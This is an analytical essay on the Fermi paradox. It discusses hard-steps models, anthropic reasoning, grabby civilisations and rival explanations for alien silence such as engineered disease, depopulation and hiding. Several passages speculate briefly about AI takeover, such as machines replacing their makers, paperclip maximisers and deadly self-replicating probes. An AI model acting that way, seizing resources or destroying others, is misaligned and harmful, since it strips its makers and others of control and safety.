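The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that at least some of the steps to intelligence are very hard. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and on current estimates the brightening Sun will end complex life here in about another billion years. Evolution and the ageing of stars are separate processes, so we would not expect them to take such similar times.

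If evolution typically needed much less time to produce intelligence than Earth had, we should have appeared early. If it needed about the same time, that would be a coincidence. Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that evolution typically needs far longer than a planet has. Most planets would then never produce intelligence, and on the few that did, it would have to appear before the planet became uninhabitable.

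A step is hard in Carter's sense if its average waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period. The chance of completing one such step by time t grows in proportion to t. With n of them in a row, the chance of completing them all grows as tⁿ. Among the planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the share that have finished by time t is therefore

(t/T)ⁿ

With four hard steps, only one in 16 of the planets that complete them all does so in the first half of its habitable period. For n hard steps and a habitable period of length T, the average time left after the last step is T/(n + 1). Earth's T is about 5.3 billion years, so four steps would leave an average of about 1.1 billion years, close to what we seem to have.

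Carter first proposed one or two hard steps, when he thought the Earth had several billion years left. He raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Hanson and colleagues point out that cancer researchers had used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cancer typically needs six or seven rare mutations in one cell. Any one cell is very unlikely to get them all, but a body has about 30 trillion cells. Cancer becomes more common with age, as the formula predicts.

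The dates are some evidence of how many hard steps there were, but little evidence of how hard each one was. On a planet that completes both, a step with an average wait of 100 billion years takes about as long as one with an average wait of 10³⁰ years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned this into an estimate. They considered four transitions (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and assumed that the average wait for each could be anything from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years, with every power of ten equally likely. Before they included any dates, they found an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. When they included the dates of the four transitions on Earth, that probability fell to 0.03%. The probability that the chance is above one in 10²⁴ fell from 71% to 11%, so they concluded that we may well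 be the only intelligent species in the observable universe.

The dates rule out very quick and reliable evolution, but how extreme the result is depends on the longest waits assumed possible at the start, because no date on Earth can exclude very long waits. With three transitions and a maximum wait of about 40 billion years for each, the chance of intelligence would have a 10% probability of being above one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that maximum unrealistically low. They also acknowledge that the self-indication assumption, which Olson used to estimate visible expanders, would reverse their conclusion.

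### Late because of the air

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Daniel Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that would have greatly delayed our arrival, and they suggest a lack of oxygen. People need air with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history so far had passed. Open fires, and so any industry based on burning fuel, need almost 90% of today's level. If oxygen builds up at a pace set by geology, intelligence may have come fairly soon after Earth could support it.

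Supporters of hard steps also point out that life, complex cells and oxygen-releasing photosynthesis each seem to have arisen only once. Mills and colleagues reply that other origins may have left no trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria around 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done the same. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would think this had happened only once. The first success may also have prevented a second, as when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

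Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. On other planets oxygen might build up too slowly, or not at all, in which case the hard step would be geological. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of their model in which the last two transitions could not happen until oxygen had risen. This made short waits much more probable, but more than 60% of the probability still fell on planets with less than a one in 10¹² chance of intelligence. The delay explains our late arrival without hard steps, but it doesn't show that the steps were easy.

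### How quickly life began

The dates look most encouraging for abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, uses a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived 4.2 billion years ago, about 200 million years after the oceans formed. He finds odds of at least 13 to 1 in favour of life starting quickly rather than slowly in Earth-like conditions. Earlier evidence had given odds of about 4 to 1 from microfossils and 9 to 1 from carbon in an ancient crystal.

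The 13 comes from a simple calculation that assumes intelligence is a hard step. If the origin of life is also a hard step, then on a planet like ours it is equally likely to have happened at any time in the past 4.4 billion years, and the chance that it happened in the first 200 million is about 4.6%. If life starts easily, it would almost certainly have begun by then. Life's early start therefore favours easy life by about 22 to 1. But two hard steps make an arrival as late as ours about 1.7 times as probable as one hard step does, which lowers the odds to about 13 to 1.

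Kipping cautions that the estimated date of the common ancestor is new and may not survive scrutiny, and that conditions like Earth's may themselves be rare.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) are more cautious in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They assume that life took 500 million years to appear, and find that Earth's history still doesn't rule out extremely low rates. By their formulas, the evidence favours the best-fitting rate over the very lowest by a factor of only about 3, or about 7 if we also count how late in the Sun's life we appeared. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because odds of 13 to 1 are strong evidence for someone who began undecided, but someone who began at 100 to 1 against easy life should still think it unlikely.

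The 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe comes mainly from the possibility that life seldom starts. If we treat that figure as the probability that life is slow to start, Kipping's odds reduce it to about 5%. This is a crude calculation, and the lower figure wouldn't mean that civilisations are common. Kipping's odds assume that intelligence is slow to evolve, so the Galaxy could easily be full of microbes but have no other intelligent life.

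### Why humanity might be early

Hanson and colleagues argue that we arrived very early in the history of the universe, even though we arrived late in the history of our planet. If the chance of completing six hard steps grows as the sixth power of the time available, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long. Most civilisations should therefore appear around small, long-lived stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

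One proposed explanation for why we appeared so early relies on the grabby civilisations described earlier, which spread fast and keep the space they take. If these civilisations will soon fill the universe, no one can evolve in unoccupied space after that, even around a long-lived star. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have evolved before then.

The date also lets them estimate how common grabby civilisations are. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming one within about ten million years, and that our place and time are not unusual among the origins of such civilisations. On these assumptions, our date is a random sample of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin, even if our descendants never expand. Similarly, you could estimate a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping.

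The explanation is unnecessary if planets around small stars are poorly suited to life. Planets near red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, may be exposed to violent flares or keep one side permanently facing the star. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take our own position near a larger star as evidence that red dwarf planets are over 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life than Earth. Brewer and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion that our position counts against red dwarfs having the great majority of all life. They find that red dwarfs could still have about as much life as stars like the Sun, and that much of it may lie in the future. Hanson and colleagues reply that the puzzle remains unless small stars are excluded almost entirely. They think life could develop there in other ways, for example on planets covered by ocean.

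If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the calculation that makes us look early also fails. Ivliev questions a different assumption, that grabby civilisations visibly change whatever they control. If their expansion is hard to see, an apparently empty sky doesn't prove that we are outside their territory.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that a universe divided into full and empty regions is in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. The largest regions in the model would be roughly 2.5 billion light years across. But the model gives every region the same chance of producing a grabby civilisation, and regions differ only through luck and timing. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) makes the more practical objection that critics can dismiss a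 model with many assumptions by attacking just one.

If our early date needs explaining, it counts against machine failure. If every civilisation's machines break down before they spread, no civilisation ever fills the universe and prevents later ones from arising. New civilisations could then keep appearing around small stars for trillions of years, and it would be surprising to find ourselves among the first.

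### Rarity and machine failure compared

The rarity explanation for the silence rejects the first premise of the machine failure hypothesis, that civilisations at our stage arise often. It doesn't need the other four premises, so it doesn't have to assume that civilisations build AI before probes, that their machines fail, or that the survivors give up. It also avoids Hart's objection about exceptions, because chemistry is the same on every planet and chemicals, unlike civilisations, can't notice a danger and try something else.

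The figures from Sandberg and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Their 38% is the probability that fewer than 10⁻¹⁰ civilisations exist in the Galaxy at any one time, on average. If each lasts at least 100 years, fewer than 0.01 would have arisen in the Galaxy's whole history, so 38% is also roughly the probability that nobody else ever evolved here. Suppose that civilisations are common in the other 62% of cases, and that there is a 10% chance of a law that makes all their machines fail. Given the silence, the odds of rarity against machine failure are

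0.38 to (0.62 × 0.1), or about 6 to 1

With a 1% chance of such a law, the odds favor rarity by about 61 to 1. But if Kipping's evidence reduces the probability of rarity from 38% to 5%, a 10% chance of a law makes machine failure about twice as likely as rarity. This assumes that at least one living planet in 1,000 produces intelligence. A single very hard step after the origin of life would make rarity more likely again.

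All these results rest on probabilities that nobody has measured. We know of only one planet with life, and we would have found ourselves on a planet with life however rare such planets are. Rarity can explain any lack of alien signals if the assumed probability of life or intelligence is small enough, at least until searches for life elsewhere constrain that probability.

A defender of machine failure could do the same with the pass probability. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion could change if the later factors in the Drake equation were as uncertain as the origin of life. But we know how chemistry could produce extremely small probabilities, because the number of possible arrangements multiplies with every part. Nobody has found a comparable reason why only one advanced machine in a hundred million would succeed, rather than one in ten. Crawford, who considers only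 rarity and deliberate concealment viable explanations, also suspects that one or more of the biological factors is very low.

The two explanations can both be true. Suppose that the early steps are so hard that only five other civilisations have ever arisen in the Galaxy, and that machine failure stops each of them independently with a probability of 80%. The chance that it stops all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Machine failure then doesn't have to be nearly certain to explain the silence, because so few civilisations could have escaped it. If no other civilisation has ever existed, machine failure does not help explain the silence, but our own machines could still fail and leave the Galaxy with no civilisation.

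## Rival explanations in which civilisations end otherwise or stay unseen

Machine failure has several rival explanations that also allow civilisations to arise often. In some, civilisations die out from another cause, such as war, disease or too few births. In others, they survive but stay at home or out of sight. The first group faces the same difficulty as machine takeover, because if capable machines outlive their makers, we still have to explain why we don't see the machines.

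### War and engineered disease

If a war or plague killed nearly everyone on Earth today, our machines would soon stop too, since power stations, mines and chip factories need people to run them. This would change once industry could maintain and extend itself in space, which Ivliev guessed might take humanity 50 to 200 years. A disaster that kills only the machines' makers must therefore strike before then to explain a civilisation's silence.

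Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, offers a simple way to estimate the chance of this. Let E be the number of people, groups or governments that could each end their civilisation, and P the chance per year that any one of them does so. If they act independently and the first attempt always succeeds, the chance that the civilisation lasts y years is

(1 − P)^(Ey) ≈ e^(−EPy)

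Half of all such civilisations are gone after about 0.7/(EP) years.

Sotos puts E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Biotechnology could make it far larger. More than 1.5 million people published scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and about 180,000 of them published at least five. Sotos uses these figures as a rough guide to how many people could exploit a dangerous technique if someone discovered one. He doesn't claim that they could end civilisation now.

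The table applies the formula to four cases. The first uses the highest annual risk at which two nuclear powers would have a median survival of 1,000 years.

| Number able to end the civilisation | Chance that each does so in a year | Median survival | Chance of lasting 200 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,900 | 1,000 years | 87% | 0.1% |
| 180,000 | 1 in a billion | 3,900 years | 96% | 17% |
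| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 700 years | 82% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 7 years | 2 in a billion | almost zero |

In the third case, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would last 56,000 years, which Sotos argues is severe enough to be the Great Filter. But a civilisation could escape sooner by building industry that can run without its makers. If that takes 200 years, 82% of civilisations would last long enough. Sotos also considers growth in the number of dangerous people. If that number grows by 2% a year, median survival falls from 700 years to 135, and the chance of lasting 200 years falls to about 7%. That would still leave millions of survivors among the 100 million civilisations that Garrett's figures imply.

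Only the last case would make silence likely. It requires an average of one attempt every ten years, all of them successful, and conditions about as bad on nearly every inhabited planet. If the third case were typical but one civilisation in a million had a risk a thousand times lower, perhaps because its members were unusually peaceful or its biology was hard to attack, about 95 of the 100 million civilisations would remain after 56,000 years. Sotos notes that differences between the members of one civilisation can only shorten its life, since a single determined killer is enough to end it. Differences between civilisations, however, make it more likely that the safest ones will survive.

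A civilisation attacked with an engineered germ has to detect and identify it, develop and test a remedy, and make and distribute billions of doses before the infection takes hold. Capable AI could speed up most of these steps, but it could also teach more people to make such germs. If it made ten times as many people dangerous but its defences stopped nine attacks in ten, the two effects would cancel out.

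A nuclear war would destroy factories and power lines along with people, so it might silence even machines that could have run without people, whereas a germ would leave every machine intact. Sotos suggests that a civilisation of networked machines could have epidemics too, in the form of malware, and that these might be easier to create because software is less diverse than living things. A malware attack that disabled the machines would count as machine failure if the civilisation depended on them, since the definition covers breakdowns from any cause.

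### Falling birth rates

A civilisation could also end more slowly, and without an enemy, through depopulation. Dougan notes that the average number of children per woman fell worldwide from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 to keep its size. He expects the average to settle at about 1.35, which would make each generation 64% as large as the one before. The population would then shrink tenfold in a little over five generations, or about 150 years. He forecasts that it will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and fall to 10,000 around the year 3000. If the average settled at 0.6, the population would reach 10,000 by 2434.

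Dougan thinks other intelligent species would follow the same path. They would have few predators, lose few of their young, learn to prevent pregnancy and eventually find other ways of life more attractive than raising children. He points out that no advanced economy has reversed the fall in its birth rate.

That record covers a few generations of one species, and the forecast treats the species as if everyone behaved alike. Suppose that one person in a million belongs to a community whose women have three children each, and that their children stay and do the same. The community grows by 43% per generation while everyone else shrinks by 36%, so it becomes the majority after about 500 years. Real communities lose members to the society around them, which might also persuade those who stay to have fewer children. But for every civilisation to die out this way, all such communities on every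 planet would have to start shrinking too.

Dougan also considers cloning and other artificial ways to maintain the population, and predicts that people will reject them on ethical grounds. But someone would surely accept them, and a handful of willing parents with good machines could restart a population.

Here too, AI might work in either direction. It could raise birth rates by making children cheaper and less tiring to bring up, but Dougan fears it could keep them low. A shrinking society might become so poor that people went back to having larger families, but this pressure would never arise if machines kept everyone comfortable.

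The machines are a bigger difficulty. The decline Dougan describes takes centuries, and machines take over more and more of the work. By the end they would have to feed, house and nurse an ageing population with hardly any human help, and industry that can do this is close to being able to extend itself into space. Dougan expects the machines to stop when the last person dies because nobody needs them any more. But a heating system in an empty house keeps running until somebody switches it off or something breaks, and an AI instructed to look after a city might likewise keep repairing it after everyone has died. Its makers would also have had centuries to ask it to send something of theirs to another star. Depopulation can therefore explain the silence only if people switch their machines off, never give them a task that outlives their users, or build machines that break down without them.

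### Whether a rational machine would stay at home

The astrophysicist Sergei Popov proposed in 2026 that AI might keep civilisations from settling the Galaxy by giving them good advice. In Ivliev's summary of the argument, a civilisation eventually becomes too complex for its members to steer, so they hand more of the important decisions to AI. If the main motives for settling the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would drop the project. Rudolf Albrecht anticipated part of this argument in a 1988 chapter, which warned that computers might turn people into passengers in the conquest of space and that the technology needed for expansion could change the reasons for it.

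Popov's idea has a clear advantage over war and disease as an explanation, because a good argument against expansion holds everywhere and so could affect every civilisation, like the laws of failure considered earlier. But whether expansion is rational depends on what the civilisation wants. The same AI might advise people who care only about comfort to stay at home and people who want their descendants to outlive their star to leave.

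Ivliev replies that AI might put an end to space travel for prestige, with its flags, heroic crews and empires, but would still send small probes as insurance. His 10 kg probe would need only about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules to reach 1% of the speed of light. It could carry scientific and cultural archives, or genetic material for restoring living things after a disaster at home. It could also study an inhabited planet more closely than any telescope.

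Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that self-replicating probes could get out of control and infect the Galaxy, and suggested that advanced civilisations might avoid building them. Ivliev thinks a careful AI would guard against this by limiting how often each probe could copy itself. He adds that if a civilisation didn't want to disturb life elsewhere, its probes could observe inhabited planets from a distance and land only on airless bodies.

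These limits would have to be in the probes from the start, because an order to stop would take a thousand years to reach a probe a thousand light years away. Every copy would also have to keep the limits. If one line of probes lost its limit through an error, it could outgrow all the others, so a civilisation that wanted to expand quietly would need very reliable machines.

Universe Today's account of Ivliev's paper focuses on quiet civilisations that we may be overlooking. Ivliev thinks it more likely that no old civilisation within reach of us ever built self-extending industry in space. If any had, he would expect at least a few of their probes to be in or near the Solar System. His argument is compatible with machine failure, because something must have stopped old civilisations before they could send backups that needed few resources, and he mentions the difficulty of making AI safe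 as one part of it.

### When more is hardly better

Daniel Vallstrom gives a different reason for restraint in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*. Beyond a certain point, extra resources do very little good. Studies of people find that well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. Vallstrom defines a gain as having diminishing returns if it eventually grows more slowly than any root of the resources used, even the thousandth root, which is true of the logarithm.

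If a civilisation's well-being rises by one unit each time its energy supply grows tenfold, going from one star to two adds 0.3 units. Once it has 100 billion stars, one more adds about four trillionths of a unit. Such a civilisation would stop expanding as soon as the effort of acquiring another star outweighed the gain, and might never fill a galaxy.

However, the same reasoning supports a few early colonies. Vallstrom notes that backups also have diminishing returns. If each colony has a 50% chance of surviving some disaster, the first adds 50 percentage points to the chance that something survives, the second adds 25, and the tenth adds about 0.1. A civilisation might therefore want ten colonies but not ten thousand. Expansion stops there if the colonies regard one another as backups, but continues across the Galaxy if each wants ten of its own.

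Some goals don't have diminishing returns. For a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, the trillionth is worth as much as the first. Vallstrom answers that evolution, broadly understood, favours cooperation among machines as it does among animals, and that cooperative machines would need a good reason to do anything as disruptive as taking over a galaxy. But this pressure acts only where there are others to cooperate with, and a single AI in charge of its planet has no partners to lose by behaving badly.

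Vallstrom also reasons in the other direction. If old civilisations exist and have not turned the Galaxy into paperclips, they have presumably all become restrained. This argument is sound only for someone who already accepts that they exist, because the absence of paperclips could be equally well explained by there being nobody to make them.

His calculations also show how easily an unrestrained civilisation could spread. He points out that colonisation can't remain exponential, because settled places take up room and new settlers have to travel past them. On a flat surface, the number of settlements grows at most with the square of time. But this hardly delays the settlers at the front. In a simulation of a galaxy like ours, the chain of hops to the last site was less than 1% longer than a straight line. Starting near the centre and travelling at 10% of light speed, settlers would take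 about 500,000 years to fill the whole Galaxy.

### Turning inward, sleeping, hiding and hunting

In John Smart's transcension hypothesis, advanced civilisations turn to ever denser and more efficient computers instead of expanding to the stars. They would be hard to see because they'd need very little space. Ivliev objects that packing everything into one place makes it easier to lose, and that a civilisation could spend nearly all its resources on its computers and still have enough left for a few probes. It would decline to send them only if it saw no risk at home or didn't care whether anything survived.

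In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed the aestivation hypothesis, that civilisations are sleeping through the present era. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a computer could do more with the same supply once the universe had cooled. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel disputed the physics in a 2019 reply. A sleeping civilisation would also need to guard its fuel, because stars would burn some of it during the wait and anyone still awake could take the rest.

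The dark forest explanation takes its name from a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. It holds that civilisations all hide because none can be sure of another's intentions and any of them might strike first. But a species has to discover the danger before it can hide. Earth's atmosphere has contained plenty of oxygen for about 400 million years, and anyone with a good enough telescope could have noticed it long before humans existed. Fear could account for missing radio signals, but it does less to explain why no frightened civilisation has quietly occupied the systems around its own, where a rival might otherwise appear.

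Under the deadly-probe hypothesis, which David Brin discussed in 1983, self-replicating machines search for young civilisations and destroy them. Bailey's AI offspring of some earlier species would be an example. A single exception would create the silence rather than end it, because one reckless civilisation could have sent such machines everywhere. The machines would have to keep working undetected for hundreds of millions of years, which is almost the opposite of machine failure. They also seem to have missed Earth or to be slow, since it has sent out radio signals for about a century, and they could have wiped out its animals long before then.

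### Slow or patchy settlement

Perhaps civilisations do expand but haven't reached us. Geoffrey Landis suggested in 1998 that settlement spreads like liquid through porous rock, filling some regions and leaving others empty, because ships have a limited range and some colonies never send out colonies of their own.

A simplified version shows why a small difference can matter so much. If each colony has six suitable systems within range and a 10% chance of settling each one, it founds 0.6 new colonies on average. The numbers shrink with every generation, and the whole expansion averages

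1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 settlements

With a 20% chance, each colony founds an average of 1.2 others, and the expansion may continue indefinitely. Neighbouring colonies compete for the same systems, so the chance needed for continued expansion would be somewhat higher than this calculation suggests. Just above that threshold, settlement would still bypass some regions, and we could live in one of them.

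Such gaps might not last. Nearby stars typically drift past each other at tens of kilometres per second. At 20 kilometres per second, a star moves ten light years in about 150,000 years, so a colony at the edge of a gap would keep getting new neighbouring stars. Its inhabitants could also change their minds or build better ships. For this explanation to work, each region has to stay empty despite these changes for as long as colonies surround it.

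Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed in 2009 that civilisations which grow too fast collapse, and that those which last grow slowly or not at all. The first claim is hard to dispute if growth is exponential. An economy whose energy use rose by 2% a year would need all the light of 100 billion stars about 1,300 years after it outgrew a single star. By then its fastest ships could have crossed barely 1% of the Galaxy, so it would have to slow down or fail.

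However, a civilisation can spread without growing exponentially, and even a very slow expansion has had time to reach us. Settlers moving ten light years at a time would have to pause for about a million years at each stop to take as long to cross the Galaxy as it has existed. Sustainability could explain slow expansion, but million-year pauses at nearly every stop need a further explanation.

A collapse from growing too fast would also raise the question of what happened to the civilisation's machines. An AI could help by planning within limits its makers ignored, or it could speed up the growth that ruined them. If the AI's own demand for energy caused the collapse and shut the AI down too, this would come close to machine failure. The main difference is that the AI might have worked perfectly until its supplies ran out.

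### Exceptions that can come at any time

All these explanations have the weakness that Hart identified, since one civilisation that behaves differently could fill the Galaxy. If civilisations die out, each has to end only once, provided it never recovers, whereas a civilisation that survives quietly can change its behaviour at any time.

Take a civilisation that stays at home for a billion years. Suppose that in every thousand years there is a one-in-a-million chance that some group breaks away and starts to expand. The chance that nobody ever does is

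(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

With ten such civilisations, the chance that all of them stay at home is about one in 20,000. Ivliev makes a similar point without numbers. He calls universal refusal to expand a strong assumption, because a small minority that valued backups or exploration would be enough to break it.

Voluntary silence is a weaker explanation if a minority might want to leave. Machine failure has this problem only if the machine's makers survive, since they might want to leave too. But machine failure has less precedent. People have shown restraint by giving up projects they could afford, and civilisations have fallen, but nobody has seen an advanced AI fail so badly that its civilisation never recovered.

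### A quiet machine and a broken one

A machine that stays quiet has failed only if its civilisation relied on it to do something else. An AI has therefore not failed if it advises against an expensive monument in space, or if it sends no probes because its makers asked it not to.

Other cases differ only in details that would be invisible from outside. Imagine two computers switched off to wait for a colder universe, one of which will restart on the right date while the other has a faulty clock and never will. They will be equally cold and still for the next trillion years, though only the second has failed. A civilisation that has withdrawn into its computers could also look the same as a wirehead with a limited reward, since both would protect their hardware and largely ignore everything else. They would differ only in whether their makers wanted this, and the makers may have left no record.

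An astronomer on another planet can observe only what leaves the system, such as light, heat, radio waves and probes. If a machine that is quiet by choice and a broken one send out the same things, or nothing, no telescope can distinguish them. A computing machine would give off waste heat, so detecting that heat would show that something still worked. We would learn much less from a lack of heat, because a sleeping machine, a broken one and an empty planet could all be equally dark.

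Even a close look at an alien probe might not show whether it had failed. Ivliev expects quiet probes to hibernate for long periods and communicate rarely. If we found an inactive one on an asteroid, we might have to disturb it to learn whether it still worked. If it then did nothing, it might have broken down, or it might have been programmed to ignore us.

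## Whether the obstacle lies behind us or ahead

Machine failure is a late filter, so it becomes more plausible if the Great Filter lies ahead of humanity. Two well-known arguments address whether it does: Nick Bostrom's, which starts from what we might find on Mars, and Katja Grace's, which starts from the fact that we exist.

### Why Bostrom hopes Mars is dead

Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hopes that probes will find no trace of life on Mars. His reasoning runs as follows:

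1. The observable universe contains a vast number of planets where life could start, and we see no civilisation from any of them.
2. A Great Filter must therefore stop nearly all of them, either before our stage or after it.
3. If life began independently on two planets of one star, it must start easily and have begun millions of times in the Galaxy.
4. The origin of life is then not the filter, so the filter is more likely to lie ahead.
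5. If it lies ahead, we have no reason to expect better luck than other civilisations at our stage.

Suppose you give a 40% probability to a filter at the origin of life, 40% to one at a later biological step and 20% to one ahead of us. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would rule out the origin of life and raise the chance that the filter is ahead to 33%. Fossil fish would be worse news, raising that chance to 83% if they also ruled out nine-tenths of the later biological possibilities. Finding no life on Mars would be only mildly reassuring. If Mars had a 30% chance of producing life in a universe where life starts easily, the chance that the filter is ahead would fall from 20% to 17%.

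Step 3 requires Martian life to be unrelated to ours. Impacts have thrown rocks from Mars to Earth, so microbes on the two planets could share an ancestor. If they did, we would learn little from Martian life about how easily life begins. Turchin's *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* considers life that can also travel between stars. Life that began once could then spread to billions of planets, so the silence would not be explained even if life very rarely begins.

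How much step 4 should raise your estimate of a late filter depends on how likely you thought the other early steps were to be the filter. Someone who put 40% on the origin of life, 59% on the later biological steps and 1% on a late filter would raise that 1% to only 1.7% after finding microbes. Bostrom himself considers the origin of complex cells a strong candidate for the filter.

Step 2 leaves out civilisations that have passed the filter and are hiding from us. Bostrom can't rule them out, but he sets them aside as less plausible. On step 5, he writes that we would have to fear a premature end, but a late filter could also stall a civilisation without killing anyone.

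### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

Bostrom treats our existence as no evidence about how common intelligent life is, because every observer in any universe comes from a planet where it evolved. Grace's argument needs a rule that makes it evidence. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, state the two main candidates:

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, meaning all the observers who ever exist and whom you count as relevantly like yourself.
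- Under the self-indication assumption, which Olson used in his estimate of visible expanders, you also take your existence as evidence for worlds with many observers, in proportion to their number.

Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* describes a case by Bostrom and the philosopher John Leslie in which the two rules give different odds. A coin toss decides how many people exist, ten for heads and 1,000 for tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of these people. Before you know your room number, self-sampling gives even odds, while self-indication favours tails by 100 to 1. You then learn your number is between 1 and 10. Everyone has such a number after heads, but only 1% do after tails, so the odds shift by a factor of 100 towards heads. Self-sampling now favours heads by 100 to 1, and self-indication gives even odds.

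Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument. About 70 billion people were born before you. If there will only ever be 200 billion, your place in the order is 1,000 times as probable as it would be among 200 trillion, so you should expect humanity to end sooner than you thought. Self-indication favours the larger total by the same factor of 1,000 and cancels the effect. Grace's post *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains why:

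(observers in your position ÷ all observers) × all observers = observers in your position

The first factor comes from self-sampling and the second from self-indication. In each world, only one person has your birth rank, however many people are born later, so the two worlds end up equally likely.

### Grace's argument

Grace (2010) pointed out in *SIA doomsday* that self-indication gives no such relief when the number of observers in our position is itself in doubt. Hanson explained the idea in *Very Bad News* with three possible worlds of three planets each. Only one planet in each world gets past the filter, which acts before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second and before expansion in the third. The worlds therefore contain one, one and three planets with intelligent life, and self-indication gives a probability of three-fifths to the last, where the filter is still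 to come.

The effect is much larger with realistic numbers. Suppose that in a lonely world one civilisation reaches our stage and is certain to expand, while in a crowded world a million reach it and each has a one-in-a-million chance of expanding. Both worlds produce about one expanding civilisation. If they seemed equally likely at first, self-indication favours the crowded one by a million to one. The silence makes little difference, because for any civilisation in the crowded world there is a 37% chance that none of the others expands. The odds are then about 370,000 to 1 that our own chance of expanding is one in a million.

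Even strong initial doubts about a heavy late filter may not outweigh this argument. Suppose one star in 10²² gets through the whole filter. If half of the filter, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead of us, then one star in 10¹¹ reaches our stage. If only a factor of ten lies ahead, one star in 10²¹ does. The heavy late filter allows 10¹⁰ times as many civilisations like ours, which would turn odds of a billion to one against it into 10 to 1 in favour.

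Under self-sampling, the answer depends on the reference class. Suppose a civilisation that expands eventually has a billion times as many observers as one at our stage.

| Rule | Who is in the reference class | Odds for the crowded world, before counting the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | Makes no difference | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| Self-sampling | Only civilisations at our stage | 1 to 1 |
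| Self-sampling | The expander's descendants as well | About 1,000,000 to 1 |

If the descendants count, finding ourselves at such an early stage would be surprising, but less so in the crowded world, where early observers make up a larger share. In her honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) also examined a third rule, which weights each world by the chance that anyone in it has exactly our experiences and usually agrees with self-indication. She concluded that we should raise our estimate of the risk of extinction if any of the three rules is right. The middle row of the table is an exception, and someone who thinks that only civilisations at our stage belong in the reference class can ignore her argument.

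### Why an expanding AI gains nothing from it

Bostrom's list of possible late filters included a superintelligence with destructive goals. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson credits Grace with the objection, which Lewis later developed, that we would see a powerful AI that left a visible mark on the universe. Self-indication strengthens this objection because it gives little weight to worlds with few observers like us. If expanding machines regularly replaced their makers, our empty sky would mean that few civilisations had reached our stage.

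*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* gives a similar argument for not worrying much about AI. If we are not unique, something must limit civilisations like ours, and it can't be an AI that consumes resources without end. But, as Lewis pointed out, we could be unique and still be in danger from our own AI.

The objection doesn't apply to machine failure, because broken machines would leave nothing for us to see in the sky, however many civilisations built them. Grace's argument therefore applies in full to machine failure, as it does to every other quiet late filter. Hanson's list of the remaining filters includes engineered pandemics, nuclear war, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and self-copying nanomachines that spread only slowly. He doesn't list machine failure, though he allows for dangers he hasn't named. He drastically raised his estimate of the risk of human extinction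 because of Grace's argument, but still thought it most likely that almost all of the filter was behind us.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom and Ćirković reject self-indication because it would let a philosopher settle a question in physics without an experiment. In their example, physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between two equally good theories of the universe, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, since self-indication already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely.

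The physicist Ken Olum accepted that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally likely beforehand, but suggested that we might consider a universe less likely the larger it is. Bostrom and Ćirković answered with a second case, which is closer to Grace's. In this case the universe is the same size under both theories, but under one of them civilisations are a trillion times denser, though still too sparse for anyone to see a neighbour. The philosopher bets on the dense universe and loses when an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong favours the sparse one. The philosopher still considers the dense universe a million times more likely, and bets on it again.

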